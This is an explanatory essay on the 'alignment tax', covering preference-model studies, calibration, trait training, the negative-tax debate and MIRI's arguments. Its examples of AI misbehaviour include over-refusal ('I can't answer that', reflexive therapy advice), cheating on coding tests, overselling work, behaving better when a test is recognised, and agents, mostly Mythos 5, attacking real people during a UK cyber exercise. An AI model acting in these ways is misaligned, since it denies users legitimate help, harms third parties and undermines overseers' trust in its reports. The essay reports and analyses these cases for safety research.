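Anthropic's bonus compares a helpful and harmless assistant with a raw model, so it doesn't show what the harmlessness training cost. Bai and colleagues measured part of that cost in their preference models, which they trained to minimise

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness.

Each L is the model's error in predicting people's choices on one kind of data, and λ is the weight on harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13M model and by 1.5% in the 52B model. A larger preference model may be better at recognising harmful requests, and so able to judge them by a different standard from harmless ones.

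The conflict also appeared in the assistants. Early versions advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. When people judged models only on helpfulness, they preferred those trained for helpfulness alone. The team partly blamed its data. Workers testing for harm had marked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to a bad request. The model could therefore easily get a high score by replying "I can't answer that."

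In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used Anthropic's data to train 54 reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, both much smaller than Anthropic's largest. Some were trained only on helpfulness, some only on harmlessness, and some on both. On helpfulness tasks, the models trained on both got right only 57% of the comparisons that at least one of the single-goal models did. This figure overstates the loss, because it measures one model against the combined successes of two. Across the 17 helpfulness scores, the models trained on both averaged 50.3%, and those trained only on helpfulness averaged 51.3%.

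The two aims conflicted because they relied on many of the same neurons. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from a specialist model into a mixed model, the mixed model's judgements moved towards the specialist's.

Better training can reduce the helpfulness lost to refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with a method that rewards the most helpful answer possible within safety limits. Such an answer might give general information and suggest a safer alternative. In a controlled experiment, the model trained with this method was safer than the refusal-trained model on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. The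 method is close to the remedy that Bai and colleagues had proposed for their own data.

But both of OpenAI's models had safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure the full loss of capability compared with a model that had none. Running the same capability tests on a recent helpful-only model and its fully aligned version would measure this more directly, but such results are hard to find in public.

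### Later checks on stronger models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The prompts included worked examples with explanations, so this matches Anthropic's finding that large models score about the same before and after RLHF in few-shot tests. It does not support the idea that the alignment tax grows with model size.

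GPT-4 did become less calibrated, which accuracy doesn't measure. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The base model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and the later training damaged this significantly. Anthropic's definition of an honest assistant includes calibration, so by that standard GPT-4 became less aligned in one respect. It also became less useful to anyone who relied on its stated probabilities.

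The problem persists, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it partly to tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly scores higher on average by guessing, and training for high scores encourages it to sound sure. Its average exam score can stay the same or rise while this happens.

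A more recent OpenAI experiment used a stricter baseline than a raw model. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with invented conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users. It also scored at least as well on four tests of capability and instruction following, shown here as percentages.

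| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait data | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically clear, but the other two could be due to chance. Learning to follow instructions is unlikely to explain the gains, because the standard model started from the same point and had just as much reinforcement learning, and the two models' instruction-following scores barely differ. The trait-trained model also cheated less on coding tests. A habit of fixing the program instead of tricking the test might help with real software, but the team didn't test that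 explanation.

Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no loss of capability, which is sensible because two training runs might differ somewhat even with identical data. They also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and its alignment scores did not significantly improve. They report no capability scores for this model, so the gains in science and coding could come from the conversations and not from the reward for good behaviour. The trait training also had a small drawback, as refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

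## The dispute over negative alignment taxes and the older assumptions

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, argued that some safety techniques make AI more capable and that researchers should look for more of them. Their main example was RLHF. They wrote that GPT-4 is both safer and far more useful than its base model, and that all the leading laboratories have adopted RLHF to some degree, including some that seem to care little about alignment. Nobody had to force the laboratories to use RLHF, because their products would have been worse without it.

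Berg and colleagues expect competition to push developers towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers recommend. If a safety technique has no drawbacks, a careless developer has no reason to avoid it, but may still not bother to use it unless it improves the product. The best case they imagine is a technique that eliminates the risk of catastrophe and adds so much capability that nobody could compete without it.

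They don't think RLHF is that technique, and they expect it to fail on much more advanced systems. One alternative they discuss is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, as the strongest evidence that process supervision improves both capability and safety, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents don't say whether the company trained o1 that way. Another idea is to build something like empathy into an AI, so that it considers other people's interests when it plans. The argument for this is based on a hypothesis about human brains and has no test scores to support it.

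A commenter suggested training on large artificial datasets that show good conduct, and Berg and colleagues agreed that this might have a negative tax. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried something close to that proposal, using invented conversations. Their experiment supports the general idea of a negative tax better than the popularity of RLHF does, because the comparison model was also given ordinary training to make it useful.

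The post opened with a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work. One commenter objected that both statements are extreme, since "some probability" could be tiny and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap. A researcher could be very wary of advancing capabilities and still disagree with both. The survey shows that most of these researchers reject the absolute positions, but it had no question on whether they expect alignment to add at least as much capability as it removes.

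### Whether helpfulness training counts as alignment

Seth Herd, who works on aligning AI agents, objected that a technique can serve both safety and capability and still carry an alignment tax when used for safety. His example was an agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting. Its developer can make it check whether the plan will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Thinking ahead may well improve the agent's performance, but also checking the ethics takes slightly longer. Berg and colleagues accepted this for techniques that developers can use for either goal, but they thought that other techniques inherently improve both, and gave RLHF as the best example.

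RLHF doesn't fit that description well, because developers choose what the human raters reward. Herd thought that telling raters to reward only helpfulness would probably make a model more capable, not less. Another commenter made a similar distinction about GPT-4's training, saying that learning to answer questions made the model more useful and arguably more dangerous, while learning to withhold dangerous answers made it safer and slightly less useful. On this view, helpfulness training is product development, and the fair comparison is between the finished assistant and a helpful-only model. Berg and colleagues replied that it was a stretch to count refusals as a lack of capability. They argued that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond refusals.

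The reply is accurate, but it doesn't answer the objection. A developer with no interest in safety would still train its model to be helpful, because few customers will pay for a program that answers a question with more questions. Competitive pressure therefore depends on the difference between a helpful-only model and a fully aligned one, which comparing GPT-4 with its base model doesn't measure.

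Helpfulness does seem related to alignment, though, since an assistant that ignores instructions isn't doing what its developers intend. One commenter argued that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing, which makes a bonus almost automatic. In the commenter's example of a real tax, a base model would sometimes write expert code with a deliberate hidden flaw, while the RLHF model would reliably write beginner's code without one.

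Another objection was that spending on alignment is a tax, even when test scores go up, if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to raise capability. If a million dollars of alignment training adds two points to a score and a million dollars of other training would have added three, the laboratory has given up a point. Berg and colleagues answered that alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, because both models used the same amount of computing power.

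The harshest critic in the comments argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because training a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad removes the warning signs without fixing the underlying problem. The critic added that RLHF speeds up AI development by making AI more profitable. Berg and colleagues called the claim that RLHF makes alignment worse empirically false for current models, which might otherwise tell anyone how to make anthrax or a bomb. That is a good reason to use RLHF against misuse, but it doesn't address the worry that RLHF makes dangerous models harder to recognise. Berg and colleagues agreed that RLHF's success doesn't show that alignment is going well.

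They also accepted that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI, so they wanted techniques strong enough to draw the whole industry towards safe designs. This concession makes their case compatible with Yudkowsky's, because RLHF can make today's models more useful on balance even if an aligned superintelligence would take 50% longer to build.

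*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* makes a more guarded version of the economic argument. It predicts that as AI systems act more independently, safety will become critical to their usefulness and customers will pay for it, but it cautions that markets adapt slowly and the technical work takes time. The alignment bonus may therefore come too late for some of the systems that need it.

### What deep learning changed in the older argument

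Yudkowsky's 2017 thesis about development time relied on assumptions about how a careful team would work, and some of them are out of date. For instance, he assumed that an AI wouldn't learn to recognise human values just by learning about the natural world, so somebody would have to supply them separately. Language models learn about values from the same human writing they learn everything else from. According to *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), arguments from before about 2022 relied on the premise that nobody could convey their meaning or values to a computer, which is no longer true. But Yudkowsky also treated getting an AI to act on values as separate work, and an AI that recognises values may still not act on them.

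He also expected alignment to need separate, purpose-built parts. Developers instead adjust the network they already have. InstructGPT's final fine-tuning runs used only about 1.8% as much computing power as GPT-3's pretraining. That figure measures computing power, not time, and leaves out human labour and the training of the reward model. Even so, alignment hardly looks like a second engineering project on the scale of the first. However, separate parts have started to return. Anthropic protects some of its newest models with classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of misuse.

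Yudkowsky's careful team would also have kept enormous neural networks out of any role that people needed to understand. Modern assistants rely on such networks for nearly everything they do, at careful and careless companies alike. The requirement no longer puts careful companies at a disadvantage, but only because they gave it up. Engineers still can't explain why a modern AI makes a given choice, according to *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

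Much the same happened to his expectation that a careful project would keep its AI away from rented cloud computers and the internet. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and read their users' email. Experiments can't measure the tax from a precaution that nobody takes, so the low taxes in published studies partly result from lower standards.

Other assumptions have held up. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to overpower the people testing it. Yudkowsky argued that since a team doesn't know which part of its system will fail, it has to strengthen every part. If engineers had known that the Space Shuttle's O-ring seals would fail, they could have reinforced only the seals. This problem remains with deep learning and may be worse, because a neural network has few parts that anyone can inspect separately.

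Monitoring and inspection still take time, although AI now does some of the work. In 2026, Anthropic searched old test records for cases where its models had unexpectedly reached the internet. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them, which human readers could not have done in a reasonable time. Automation therefore weakens Yudkowsky's assumption that the people involved will set the pace, but it requires trusting one AI's judgement of another.

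### MIRI's reply and its critics

Yudkowsky and his colleagues don't accept that RLHF's low alignment tax refutes the thesis, because they deny that RLHF produces the kind of alignment the thesis was about. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out this view in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that modern methods can really train only for pleasant surface behaviour.

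They explain why with a comparison elsewhere in the supplement. Suppose a developer trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Each of these preferences produces a red barn, so training that rewards only red barns can't distinguish between them. But the preferences lead to different behaviour once the AI is more capable and has other options. Similarly, natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but humans later invented birth control.

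As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares point to cases where a model's behavior conflicts with its statements about that behavior. For example, ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although language models readily describe this as harmful when asked. MIRI's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* also cites a 2026 complaint by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that current models oversell their work and fail to mention problems.

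Failures like these make a model less useful as well as less aligned. Fixing them would improve a company's product, so they also support Berg and colleagues' hope for a bonus. Companies would have no such incentive to fix the failure MIRI fears most, because a model with the wrong goals might do excellent work until it could pursue those goals without being stopped. MIRI argues that many problems of this kind don't appear at safe levels of capability, so developers will have to solve them on the first attempt that matters.

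Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a lasting trade-off. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they write that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". An AI that carries out long tasks has to act on its own initiative, and they think it would be difficult to make it do so only as its user intended. A commenter on the AE Studio post made the related argument that an agent will achieve its own goals less well if it must also serve somebody else's. Berg and colleagues replied that developers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goals. This would remove the conflict inside the agent, but it assumes that developers can choose an AI's goals, which MIRI denies.

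The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of MIRI's description but rejects its conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he agrees that the motives of current AI systems may be strange and that an AI free to reshape the future would need almost perfect goals. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to go rogue, and that this allows much more room for error. He points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and are still reliable enough for real use.

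Carlsmith also thinks that people worried about alignment often count the evidence unfairly, treating each episode of bad behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard but not treating the much more common good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds it at least plausible that ordinary training will keep an AI following instructions even when it could do whatever it liked. If Carlsmith's lower standard is enough, the alignment tax could be well below what MIRI expects.

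But he doesn't think the cost is small. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated, smarter-than-human AI to turn down power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that safety progress takes time and that developers need enough of it at each stage to make the next generation safe. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about time, but he doesn't give Yudkowsky's figure of 50%.

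An accident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how well current training works in unfamiliar conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute found no resulting harm and said the test conditions didn't reflect commercial use, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

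The institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge, and their actions seem to have been aimed at solving it, so the incident isn't evidence of a secret long-term goal. This fits Carlsmith's observation that misbehaving models mostly pursue goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

More reassuring test results would be hard to interpret, because MIRI's memo cites evidence that models can recognise a test and behave better to pass it. Anthropic's spending on aligning Mythos 5 achieved only incomplete alignment, so it is at best a lower limit on what complete alignment would cost.

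### How the cost can change with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, offered a way to think about that missing cost in *Safety tax functions* (2024). Let C be the total investment in a technology's capability, and S(C) the total investment in safety needed to keep it safe at that level. Both are in the same units, such as dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax is then

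tax(C) = S(C) / C.

Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could apply them to every noisy signal with little extra effort. For problems like this, S stops growing and the tax falls as C rises. Other problems grow with the technology. New software creates new vulnerabilities, for example, so computer security needs continual investment. Many technologies have problems of both kinds, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will typically rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level.

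An invented example shows why early measurements can mislead.

| Investment in capability | Safety investment needed | Safety tax | What a constant 10% provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1,000 |

A company that always spends 10% spends more than it needs to at the first and last levels, but only a third of what it needs to in the middle. Someone who measured the tax at the first level would have thought 10% was more than enough.

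The answer also depends on how much risk people accept. In the middle row, 300 might be needed to keep the chance of disaster below 1%, while 50 might be enough to keep it below 20%. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and suggests that for AI the curves may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the same uncertainty, comparing alignment to building a steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. It could also be as hard as the Apollo programme, and little evidence so far rules that out.

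Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, the modest resources needed to align InstructGPT are weak evidence about what the hardest stage will require. But his model contains no data, and it treats spending on safety and on capability as separate, so it doesn't easily account for techniques that improve both.

### Effort and delay in 2026

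Anthropic's 2026 releases show that safety measures can take time and staff and reduce performance. The company published a report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability. A small group of partners had access at first, and later several hundred organisations did, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

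Nine weeks would reach Yudkowsky's 50% only if the model would otherwise have taken eighteen weeks or less to build. Not all of that time went into safety, since Fable 5 was a newer model. The effort was still considerable. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes moving staff from various teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers on the work.

Fable 5's safeguards send requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had set them cautiously to release the model quickly and safely. In Leike's terms, the company accepted a higher performance tax to reduce the time to deployment. A classifier it added later flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

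These drawbacks came from preventing misuse. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for trusted cyberdefenders. Lifting them makes sense only if the main danger comes from the user. A model that followed instructions perfectly would need such safeguards even more, since it would also follow a criminal's instructions. The UK incident the next month showed that the same underlying model could also cause trouble on its own.

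At launch, Anthropic also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. It withdrew the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Sharon Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). An outsider who tested the model on such work before then could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.
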